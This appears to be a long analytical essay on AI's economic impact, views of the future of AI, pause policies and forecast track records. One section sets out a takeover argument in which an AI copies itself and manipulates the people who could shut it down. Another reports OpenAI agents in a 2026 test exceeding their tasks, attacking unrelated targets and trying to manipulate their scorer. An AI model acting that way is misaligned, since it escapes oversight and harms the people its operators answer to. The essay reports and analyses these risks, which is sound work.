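Their first piece of evidence is that organised research produced only a small share of past growth. Output per hour in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Official estimates attribute 0.2 percentage points of this to private research, and public research probably contributed about as much again, which brings the total to roughly a fifth of the growth. Investment in buildings and equipment accounts for about half, and the rest comes from sources such as better management and learning on the job. American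 companies also spend about 20 times as much on other labour as on research labour, so a business that wants to make money from AI has far more ordinary work than research to automate.

These averages come from a world in which researchers are scarce, so they are weaker evidence about one with millions of cheap AI researchers. Erdil and Barnett agree that AI that only did research would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. Davidson and colleagues also find that automating a task in computer hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in ordinary production. Research may therefore have a large effect on economic growth even if it is a small part of the economy.

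Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI could advance rapidly in research alone. Improving software takes experiments as well as ideas, and experiments require chips. In American manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. If the figure for AI research were similar, they calculate that a software-only explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. They admit that nobody has a good estimate for AI research, and that the field might be unusual.

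Finally, they argue that research takes many abilities that have little to do with abstract reasoning. They list 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judge that only 6, such as writing articles, require reasoning alone. The others include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. They argue that by the time AI can do all of this, it will also be able to do most other jobs.

This argument works well for medicine but much less well for AI research, which people do almost entirely on computers. If METR is right about Anthropic, AI had already helped to double the pace there while most ordinary jobs had changed little. That isn't full automation of research, so it doesn't refute Erdil and Barnett, but the order of events looks more like the one they reject.

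Like Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold the normal-technology view, Erdil and Barnett think AI will spread through the economy job by job, perhaps over decades. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control and find other work, whereas Erdil and Barnett think AI will eventually outperform people at nearly every economically valuable task. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and Besiroglu said they expected the economy to eventually double every year or two, but probably not before 2045. Besiroglu said his forecast for the automation of all remote work was about five years, or a fifth, shorter than Erdil's. The two also founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have a financial interest in this future.

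Kokotajlo and his co-authors, who hold the intelligence-explosion view, expect AI companies to automate their own research first and the rest of the world to change afterwards. Erdil and Barnett, who hold the broad-automation view, expect repeated waves of job losses long before that, so voters and governments would have strong opinions about AI by the time it became really powerful. On the intelligence-explosion view, they might get very little such warning.

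### Investment, output and jobs so far

Building data centres is the clearest economic effect of AI at present. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a research organisation in Washington, estimates that investment in AI contributed about 0.4 percentage points to American economic growth. That is a lot for one technology, but less than the computing boom of the late 1990s contributed. He also warns that headlines about companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars often refer to plans that cover several years, and that some of the money would have gone into other computer equipment anyway. His figure will date quickly because the world's stock of AI computing power has been doubling about every seven months.

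Investment is also a poor measure of whether AI is useful. A data centre adds to output in the year a company builds it, even if nobody benefits from the computers inside. Higher output per hour in the businesses that use AI would be better evidence for the forecasts of rapid growth.

Such gains should appear first in programming, which also shows how weak links can limit a single company's output. Even after an eightfold rise in code per engineer, like Anthropic's, a company may release only slightly more software, because people still have to check the code, decide which features are worth having and persuade customers to use them.

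The evidence on jobs is harder to interpret. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen drew attention to young workers with their "Canaries" paper. In an August 2026 update, they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but found no widespread displacement of workers in general.

AI is a plausible cause of the drop in junior employment, because junior employees often do well-defined tasks that a senior colleague checks, and AI is good at this kind of work. But American interest rates also began to rise sharply in 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and around the same time technology companies cut back after hiring unusually many people during the pandemic. When companies need fewer staff, they often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, which affects young people most. Iscenko and Curto Millet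 (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, warn that blaming AI alone could lead governments to choose the wrong remedies, although they agree that young workers may well be at risk later.

Tracking the gap over time would help separate these explanations. If interest rates are the main cause, the gap should shrink after rates fall. If AI is the main cause, the gap should grow as models improve, and spread to slightly older workers as AI becomes able to do their jobs too.

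Even a serious loss of jobs among young people could be almost invisible in national figures. As a rough illustration, if young people in the jobs most exposed to AI made up 2% of all workers, a 19% fall in their employment would reduce total employment by less than 0.4%, and by less still if some of them found other work. An economist interviewed in Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse* says it is very hard to see a technology's effect on jobs while it is happening, and hard to prove it even afterwards.

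Despite this uncertainty, some people expect large job losses. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He also thinks it unlikely that new jobs will fully make up for the losses. The economist Anton Korinek doubts that AGI would eventually benefit workers as the Industrial Revolution did. The gap among young workers is in the direction Amodei predicted, but so far it is much smaller than one half, and AI may have caused only part of it.

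### Hanania's puzzle

The writer Richard Hanania accepts that people in the AI industry were right to predict rapid improvement, and that many confident claims about what AI would never do have turned out wrong. This makes him more puzzled that growth, employment and daily life look so ordinary. He argues that correctly predicting better AI doesn't automatically make someone credible when they predict that AI will transform the world.

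Faulty statistics are unlikely to be hiding much growth from AI, unless AI is very different from earlier free online services. Official figures do miss some of the value of such services, but Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free online content would have added only about 0.03 percentage points a year to American growth between 1995 and 2014.

Weak links offer a better explanation. In Jones and Tonetti's formula with σ at 0.5, if AI takes over one percentage point of the economy's original tasks every year, this adds about 1% to output in the first year, 2% in the fiftieth, 10% in the ninetieth and 50% in the ninety-eighth. Steady automation therefore produces dramatic growth almost entirely near the end. Economists who take weak links seriously would expect ordinary growth to continue alongside impressive AI for a long time. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI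 Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) draws this conclusion from Jones's work while accepting that AI will keep improving very quickly.

Narayanan and Kapoor would point to slow adoption instead, and Kokotajlo and his co-authors would say that the important changes are happening inside AI companies. Each explanation is reasonable, so ordinary growth figures are consistent with almost every position. These figures count most against the assumption that better benchmark scores soon lead to a different economy.

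If AI could reliably do whole jobs at lower cost than people and growth still didn't change, that would be much harder to explain. Present systems mostly do parts of jobs. An accountant who finishes half her tasks in a few minutes still has to do the other half, and her firm's output per accountant stays the same unless it finds more clients or employs fewer accountants.

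## Who would be in control: dominance, extinction or replacement

Most economic models of AI assume that people will keep directing the machines that do the work. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2026) sorts experts largely by whether they agree. Supporters of the dominance doctrine think that whoever builds superintelligence first will gain power over everyone else. Supporters of the extinction doctrine think that nobody will be able to control a superintelligence, and that people will probably die out or permanently lose their influence over the future. Supporters of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much of people's work without overturning how economies and states work.

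The four authors work for ControlAI and Conjecture, two London organisations that campaign about the danger of losing control of AI. That is a good reason to check how they classify people who disagree with them, though it doesn't make their scheme wrong.

### What each doctrine assumes

| Assumption | Dominance | Extinction | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is possible and may come soon | Yes | Yes | Usually no |
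| AI will speed up AI research dramatically | Yes | Usually | Disputed |
| The leader's advantage will keep growing | Yes | Not required | No |
| A superintelligence could overpower everyone else | Yes | Yes | No |
| Its operators can keep it under control | Yes | No | Yes, or the problem never arises |

Supporters of dominance and extinction agree about most of this. Both also accept that people couldn't control a superintelligence if developers built it before solving the alignment problem, the technical problem of getting an AI to act in line with its operators' goals. They disagree about whether researchers will solve that problem in time. Someone who believed in dominance but lost confidence in alignment research would move to the extinction doctrine without changing their forecasts of AI's abilities.

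### People who fit more than one doctrine

The replacement group is much more mixed than the other two. Amadori and colleagues define it by three predictions: AI won't cause a catastrophe like extinction, no single actor will take over the world, and people will still take part in the economy, even if only as consumers and owners of capital. The group therefore includes LeCun, who expects slow progress. It also includes Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who both expect very fast progress and the end of most demand for human labour.

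Their online summary, *Three main views on the future of AI*, defines replacement differently, as the belief that progress will soon level off. That definition would exclude Altman and Amodei. It also suggests that almost anyone who expects rapid progress must expect either conquest or catastrophe, which the longer paper doesn't establish.

The scheme sorts predictions better than it sorts people. The paper uses Amodei's writing on export controls to illustrate dominance, lists his estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of disaster (including deliberate misuse) under extinction, and treats his essay on AI's benefits as an example of replacement. Altman is also hard to place. In September 2026 he warned both that people might lose control of the future to AI and that power might end up with one person or company, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge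 that many experts hedge in this way.

Dominance, extinction and replacement do not cover every outcome. A reader of the online summary pointed out that some people hope to merge with AI, and that others expect a superintelligence with non-human values that are still kind enough to leave people a decent future. The three categories also have no obvious place for several companies or countries building superintelligence at about the same time and keeping it under control, which is roughly what OpenAI says it wants.

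*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, avoids some of these problems by asking how humanity might survive. It gives four routes: the science might prove too hard, people might ban the research, powerful AI might have goals that don't lead it to destroy us, or people might reliably detect and disable systems whose goals would. Only one of the four has to work. If each had an even chance of failing once the earlier ones had failed, the overall risk would be one in sixteen, or about 6%. For the risk to fall below 1%, each would need a little more than a two-thirds chance of working.

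Cappelen and colleagues argue that ruling out any significant risk requires unreasonable confidence in these routes. A single development, such as a very fast intelligence explosion, could defeat several of them at once, so even two-thirds confidence may be unreasonable. Unlike the three doctrines, their list also distinguishes a technical stall from a successful ban.

### Would the leader's gap widen?

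Dominance depends on a small lead growing into an enormous one. The argument is that once AI does the research, the company with the best AI will always improve fastest. This would hold if developers learned only from their own systems, but in practice followers learn a great deal from the leader.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind someone else. A follower can train its model on a stronger model's answers (distillation), buy last season's training data cheaply, copy published methods or steal secret ones. ChinaTalk combines several estimates of how much this helps:

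- Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk's author would add two months, because American companies hold their best models back for longer before release.
- The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, calculates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months.
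- IFP estimates that distillation cancels about half of that lead.

Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so the Chinese lag also roughly shows how far behind freely available models are. Amodei's figures are similar. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart from each other and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

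These figures are good evidence that no leader has pulled away yet, but weaker evidence that none ever will. The same lag matters more when progress speeds up. If automated research cut the doubling time for ability from seven months to one, a rival seven months behind would drop from half the leader's ability to less than 1% of it.

Copying the leader also requires access to its models. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests this and other measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. A company that used its best model only for its own research would give followers even less to copy. For now, though, Chinese companies seem to have copied most in agentic programming, where customers can still see a model's actions and a program can check the results. Agentic programming is also the ability that matters most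 for automating AI research, so the leader may find it hardest to protect its advantage in the ability it most needs to become dominant.

### From a lead to a decisive advantage

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to overpower all the others. Amadori and colleagues list several ways in which AI might provide it, including coordinated swarms of drones, defences against nuclear missiles, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and an explosion in industrial production. The leader could then stop its rivals from ever catching up by destroying their AI programmes or threatening to.

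The advantage has to be nearly complete to be much use against a nuclear power. If a country could fire 200 warheads in retaliation and the country leading in AI could stop 95% of them, ten would still arrive. The leader would also have to trust a system never used in a real war. With a lead of seven to nine months, it would have very little time to design, mass-produce and test such weapons before its rival had similar AI. Cyberattacks would be quickest because they don't require new factories. A decisive advantage therefore seems implausible at the present pace of progress, but much more plausible if AI can do years of military research and production in a few months.

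It is also unclear who would win. Amadori and colleagues point out that a democracy might win the race and then stop being a democracy, because whoever controlled the superintelligence could ignore courts, elections and the army. A single engineer could gain that control by hiding a backdoor in the system. So even someone who accepts every premise of the dominance doctrine has reason to worry about their own side winning.

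### Losing control of a superintelligence

The usual argument for the extinction doctrine has four steps:

1. Developers build a superintelligence before they have solved the alignment problem.
2. It is much better than people at planning, so it can evade their attempts to control it, for example by copying itself to other computers or manipulating the people who could shut it down.
3. Almost any goal it might have is easier to achieve with more energy and computing power, so it eventually takes resources that people need to live.
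4. Nobody can undo the mistake.

The third step seems the easiest to dispute, because an AI with modest goals might leave most of the world's resources alone. Cappelen and colleagues give another reason to expect conflict: people would be trying to control the AI, and it could achieve its goals more easily if they stopped. But this reason still assumes that the AI has goals people would want to thwart, so the argument can be no stronger than its first step.

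Constant supervision might not be enough either. Cappelen and colleagues argue that the more powerful an AI is, the more reliable the safeguards have to be. For example, a safeguard that stops 99.9% of escape attempts has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in a thousand independent attempts.

AI agents repeatedly exceeded their permissions in 2026. The best-known case was in July, when a group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. According to Amodei, as summarised by NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, the agents went beyond their assigned tasks, attacked unrelated targets and tried to manipulate the system that was scoring them. They did little tangible damage. Similar but less serious incidents happened elsewhere.

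The Hugging Face attack is stronger evidence than earlier experiments, in which researchers set up situations that tempted a model to blackmail or hack someone. The attack had real victims and involved many agents working together. It shows that current training doesn't reliably keep agents within their instructions, and that companies can fail to contain them.

The attack doesn't show that the agents wanted power or would have resisted being switched off. Their attempt to manipulate a scoring system fits a simpler explanation, that training had rewarded high scores too strongly. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably call it a security failure that better isolation would prevent. News reports are also a poor guide to how often agents misbehave, because nobody reports the millions of tasks that go as planned.

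How agents' obedience changes as they become more capable matters more than any single incident. If they became more obedient, the extinction doctrine would lose much of its support. OpenAI says its models have become harder to monitor as they improve, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*. That is a bad sign for oversight, although a model that is hard to monitor isn't necessarily disobedient.

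### Losing control without a takeover

People could also give control away, which Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and their co-authors call gradual disempowerment. It might begin when a bank lets AI approve loans because its competitors do. Armies might let AI choose targets because human commanders are too slow, and ministries might let it draft laws because no official can match its knowledge of the law. Each decision would be sensible on its own, but eventually people would no longer understand the systems they depend on well enough to take the decisions back, and switching the systems off would cause a disaster.

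People who lose their jobs could also lose their political influence. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this the "intelligence curse", by analogy with countries whose rulers live on oil money and have little reason to educate their citizens or give them rights. If governments and companies could get their wealth by renting AI workers, they would depend much less on people who can strike, quit or refuse to fight.

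This route requires neither an intelligence explosion nor a hostile AI, and it could take decades. It starts from the premises of the replacement doctrine and ends with an outcome the extinction doctrine predicts, which is probably the most serious problem with treating the two as alternatives. Slow progress would give people more time to notice the change but wouldn't necessarily stop it, though many supporters of replacement rely on it for reassurance.

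There are good reasons to doubt that people would lose all their influence. Pensioners have a lot of political influence although most of them no longer work, so people don't lose their say merely because nobody needs their labour. Voters can also still punish governments. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an NBC exit poll after the American midterm elections of November 2026, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But this shows that people have influence while the economy still depends on them, and the worry is about what happens when it no longer does.

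Solving the alignment problem might not do much to keep people in control. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI's reason, quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, is that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond control if people can't understand it. Zvi says many people now reject a deliberate "handover" of the future to AI, but he thinks the pressure for one would be very strong once superintelligence existed, and that rejecting a handover doesn't amount to having a plan.

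### Racing, stopping and adapting

Each doctrine leads to a different policy. Someone who expects dominance will want their own country to win the race, or to stop its rivals by force if it can't. Someone who expects extinction will want every country to stop, including their own. Someone who expects replacement will treat AI development as ordinary industrial competition and concentrate on adapting to its effects, for example with a basic income or by taxing capital more and labour less. Amadori and colleagues warn that countries with different beliefs could misread each other. A government that sabotaged foreign data centres to prevent its own subjugation would look like an unprovoked aggressor to one that saw AI as a technology like electricity.

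However, people's doctrines don't settle which policy they favor, because that also depends on what they expect their rivals to do. Someone very afraid of losing control of AI may still race if they think a less careful developer would otherwise build it first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but he also wants to slow down enough to build it safely.

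Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's long-standing strategy of leading the field to raise industry safety standards. He argues that competitors may copy the standards but also join the race to superintelligence, and he considers even Anthropic's standards far too low. This criticism is fair, but it would be stronger with evidence that competitors would have moved more slowly without Anthropic.

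### Pauses and speed limits

Calls to slow down came increasingly from inside the industry in 2026. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would require. It did not ask for a pause. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower improvement in AI's abilities, and OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security.

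On 30 November Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next large model by at least six weeks, until January. It also stopped using each new frontier model for research on future models' abilities for the first 14 days, except for safety work. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company moved more than 100 employees from building capabilities to alignment and security. Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators who work inside the companies. He also wants it to allow models to be blocked if they pass certain thresholds without adequate safeguards.

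A waiting period between generations of AI slows the feedback loop directly, and it has the most effect when progress is fastest. If developing each generation takes six months, a two-month wait makes it a third longer. If automated research cut the development time to one month, the same wait would make each generation take three times as long.

Eli Lifland, one of the co-authors of "AI 2027", has modelled how much time these measures would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median estimates:

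| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

In the same model, Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The model assumes an intelligence explosion, and the first row also assumes that the rule applies to every small improvement from January 2027, so the figures are more useful for comparing the measures than for predicting dates.

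OpenAI prefers standards that companies agree on among themselves, whereas Amodei wants laws. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. OpenAI suggests judging ability partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Its chief scientist has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning.

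Voluntary restraint also has little effect on companies that don't join in. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Laws would solve that problem within one country but create others. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei would give officials enormous power without explaining who would supervise them. Le Pogam also argues that if only rich companies can afford to follow the rules, the rules would protect those companies from competition.

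### How much time can one country afford?

Whether a country can slow down alone depends on its lead and on how much time safety research needs. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

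ChinaTalk is more optimistic about slowing down alone, because Chinese companies would have less to copy. If drafting is worth six months to Chinese companies and American companies release their models six months later, the Chinese companies lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the true gap hardly changes. Limits on computing power would shrink the lead more, but less than one might expect. The American advantage in computing power is 16-fold, or four doublings. If that advantage is worth 13 months and each doubling counts equally, giving up half of the American computing power would shorten the lead by a little over three months. After subtracting the benefit of drafting, the lead would fall from about six and a half months to about three.

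Lifland's and ChinaTalk's positions are therefore more similar than they seem. Slowing down without China's agreement seems an acceptable risk for a few months but not for years. They disagree mainly about how long alignment will take, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

The American government has mostly chosen not to slow the industry down. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump and the heads of several leading companies signed a voluntary accord on auditing safety in September, and that Trump has encouraged companies to police themselves. The White House also took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Members of both parties are pushing for stricter controls on exports of AI chips, which appeal both to people who want to win the race and to people who want a longer lead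 so that they can slow down.

Other politicians want to ban superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) covered a proposal by two progressive members of Congress in September. On 2 December one of them, Senator Bernie Sanders, called AI a national emergency and demanded a pause on advanced AI as well as the ban (Phillips, 2026, *Call Me A Radical*). Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House if every member votes, so a limit on the speed of AI development that Trump opposed would need considerable Republican support.

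## What each side forecast and how it turned out

Lifland wants an early pause because he now expects AI to take over AI research in 2027. Someone who expected this to happen in 2045 would have much less reason to hurry. Some of the forecasts behind such disagreements can now be checked against what happened.

The intelligence-explosion side has made the most detailed dated forecasts, so its critics have the most to check. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly forecast over decades, so in 2026 it is still too early to judge most of their predictions.

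### How "AI 2027" did in its first year

Kokotajlo already had a reputation as a forecaster when he founded the AI Futures Project to write "AI 2027". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes his 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like" as a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the four years that followed.

In February 2026 he and Lifland graded the new scenario. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that progress on what they could measure was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted.

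| Measure | "AI 2027" | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, was 72% when the scenario came out. The scenario forecast a rise of 13 points to 85%, but the score rose 2.5 points to 74.5%.

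The 65% depends a good deal on how the measures are combined. Kokotajlo and Lifland averaged over categories such as revenue and computing power. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions would have given 75%, but seven of those were about computing power, which they consider less important. They also had two possible scores for METR's time horizon, because the graph they had published with the scenario contained an error. Progress was only 66% as fast as that graph showed, but it almost exactly matched the path their model should have produced.

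AI's contribution to research scored worst, at 17% in a calculation that Second Thoughts discusses. One of the scenario's authors explained there that the score was low mostly because they had revised their estimate of the starting point. Suppose they had predicted that AI would raise the speed of research from 1.2 to 1.4 times normal, and later decided that it had gone from 1.1 to 1.23. Research speed would have made only 15% of the predicted gain measured from the original starting point, but 65% measured from the corrected one.

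The scenario's qualitative predictions were more accurate than its numerical ones. As predicted, agents for ordinary consumers struggled to find users in 2025, while coding agents began to change programmers' work.

### Later dates, then earlier ones

The scenario was never every author's best guess. When it appeared, Lifland's median date for an AI that could do all of a company's programming was 2030, three years later than the date in the story. (A median forecast is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened.)

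AI Futures Project's forecast dates moved later during 2025. In December, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model had, in large part because the group lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. Newspapers reported this as a retreat. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), following The Guardian, gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence, while Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) gave 2029 to 2032 for AGI.

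After pushing their forecasts later, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved them earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's moved by a similar amount. They define an automated coder as an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

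In the middle of 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of progress to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace. Some of the increase may come from dropping the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the large miss on SWE-bench. The project also admitted that China had not merged its AI projects under state direction by then, as the scenario predicted, and that AI companies were less secure than the scenario assumed. The largest error was in predicting how prominent AI would become in public opinion, although the project suspects it chose a poor survey to measure this.

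The same update introduced a method for estimating when the automated coder will arrive. The method subtracts 1 from the speed-up that AI gives programmers and assumes that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 when the automated coder arrives. On those estimates, the remainder must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months.

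If the current speed-up were only 1.2, the same growth would take about 33 months. If the speed-up were 2 but the doubling time were three and a half months, it would take 15 months. Small differences in figures that nobody can measure well therefore move the date by a year or more, which explains much of why the forecasts have shifted between 2027 and the early 2030s.

### The forecasts of November 2026

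The authors changed their forecasts again because METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. In their new update, quoted by Zvi, they all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. Lifland's previous median was about 2030. The authors also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

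They calculated that, if METR is right, AI is speeding up progress about five months ahead of the scenario's schedule. The scenario had AI making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR's figure is close to that, but it covers all progress, including the part that comes from more computing power, so it can imply a larger speedup in software alone. For example, if software had supplied half of the old overall pace, and AI then added 0.8 times that overall pace through better software, software progress would have become 2.6 times as fast.

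The acceleration surprised even people who expect an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo had given such a rise in the benchmark trends only about a 4% chance. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Zvi thinks they should have changed their minds months earlier, since the companies had been saying much the same thing. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

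The authors say that METR's report influenced them more than any other evidence, so their new dates depend heavily on data from one company, Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), however, reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's, even though many employees were using AI worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. Anthropic may be ahead. But if the two companies use comparable tools and only Anthropic has sped up, more of its gain than METR guessed could come from hiring or from catching up after slow years.

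Christiano's warnings carry weight partly because he used to be the leading defender of a gradual takeoff. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he speaks only for himself. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported in September that he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. In November he put numbers on several related claims:

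- If nobody slows down, there is a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, as Dwarkesh Patel summarises his view in Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.
- If companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can, the chance of an AI takeover is something like a coin flip.
- With realistic policies the chance is lower, but the risk within three years is still high.

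The first claim is about AI's abilities, and the other two are about what it will do. In the lectures presented in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano says he has no quantitative model of a takeover and no comparable past events to count. His estimate of even odds is therefore a considered judgement that nobody can check against a record. The forecast about ability will be easier to score because November 2027 isn't far away.

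It depends on nobody slowing down, and so do the AI Futures forecasts. Forecasters could use a slowdown as an excuse if superintelligence doesn't arrive, but a delay as small as Anthropic's six-week training delay shouldn't excuse a failed forecast.

A September 2026 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and others was more cautious about dates. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, it said some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. That is still very fast, and Pachocki and Clark help run companies that would automate this research.

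### What AI researchers expected in 2025

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were at universities. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, though 16 interviews included doubts about explosive growth, most often because of limited computing power.

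People at AI companies mostly saw a clear path from coding tools to automated research, while those at universities more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers said they had watched one objection after another prove false, but also said that strong believers tend to join these companies. Sceptics pointed out that the companies have investors to impress. Academics, on the other hand, risk looking like crackpots if they talk about an intelligence explosion. Both groups' explanations could be true, so the split doesn't show who is better informed.

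Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found some by searching for papers on "recursive self-improvement", and asked participants to recommend others. People who had never thought much about the subject were unlikely to be included, so these numbers shouldn't be read as a poll.

Some of their forecasts can already be checked. Fifteen participants distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder for AI. This fits the 2026 tests, in which agents did all the engineering for a research project but wrote papers that experts rejected. The participants' forecasts about secrecy were less accurate. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to reserve models that can speed up AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. Companies have held back some models for a time, but they have also sold very capable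 coding agents to anyone who will pay.

### Why surveys give such different dates

Larger panels often give dates decades later than the AI Futures Project does. Part of the difference comes from the questions.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Condition | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
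| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | None | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | It happens before 2100 | Median of 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | The same | Median of 2047 |
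| AI Impacts, autumn 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | Science continues without major disruption | 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts, autumn 2023 | Machines could fully automate every occupation | The same | 50% by 2116 |

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts. Its weaker question requires one system that can pass a conversation test, do well on a school mathematics exam and play an old Atari game. Its stronger question also requires the system to assemble a model car. An AI that could do every office job but couldn't assemble the car wouldn't count, so the later date forecast for the stronger question partly reflects expected progress in robotics.

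*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) describes an AI Impacts survey in which experts' forecasts depended heavily on wording. The survey asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when they would be able to do every occupation. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that reach the first milestone have presumably reached the second. Yet the researchers put the second 69 years after the first, so at least one of the two answers must be a poor guide to what they believe.

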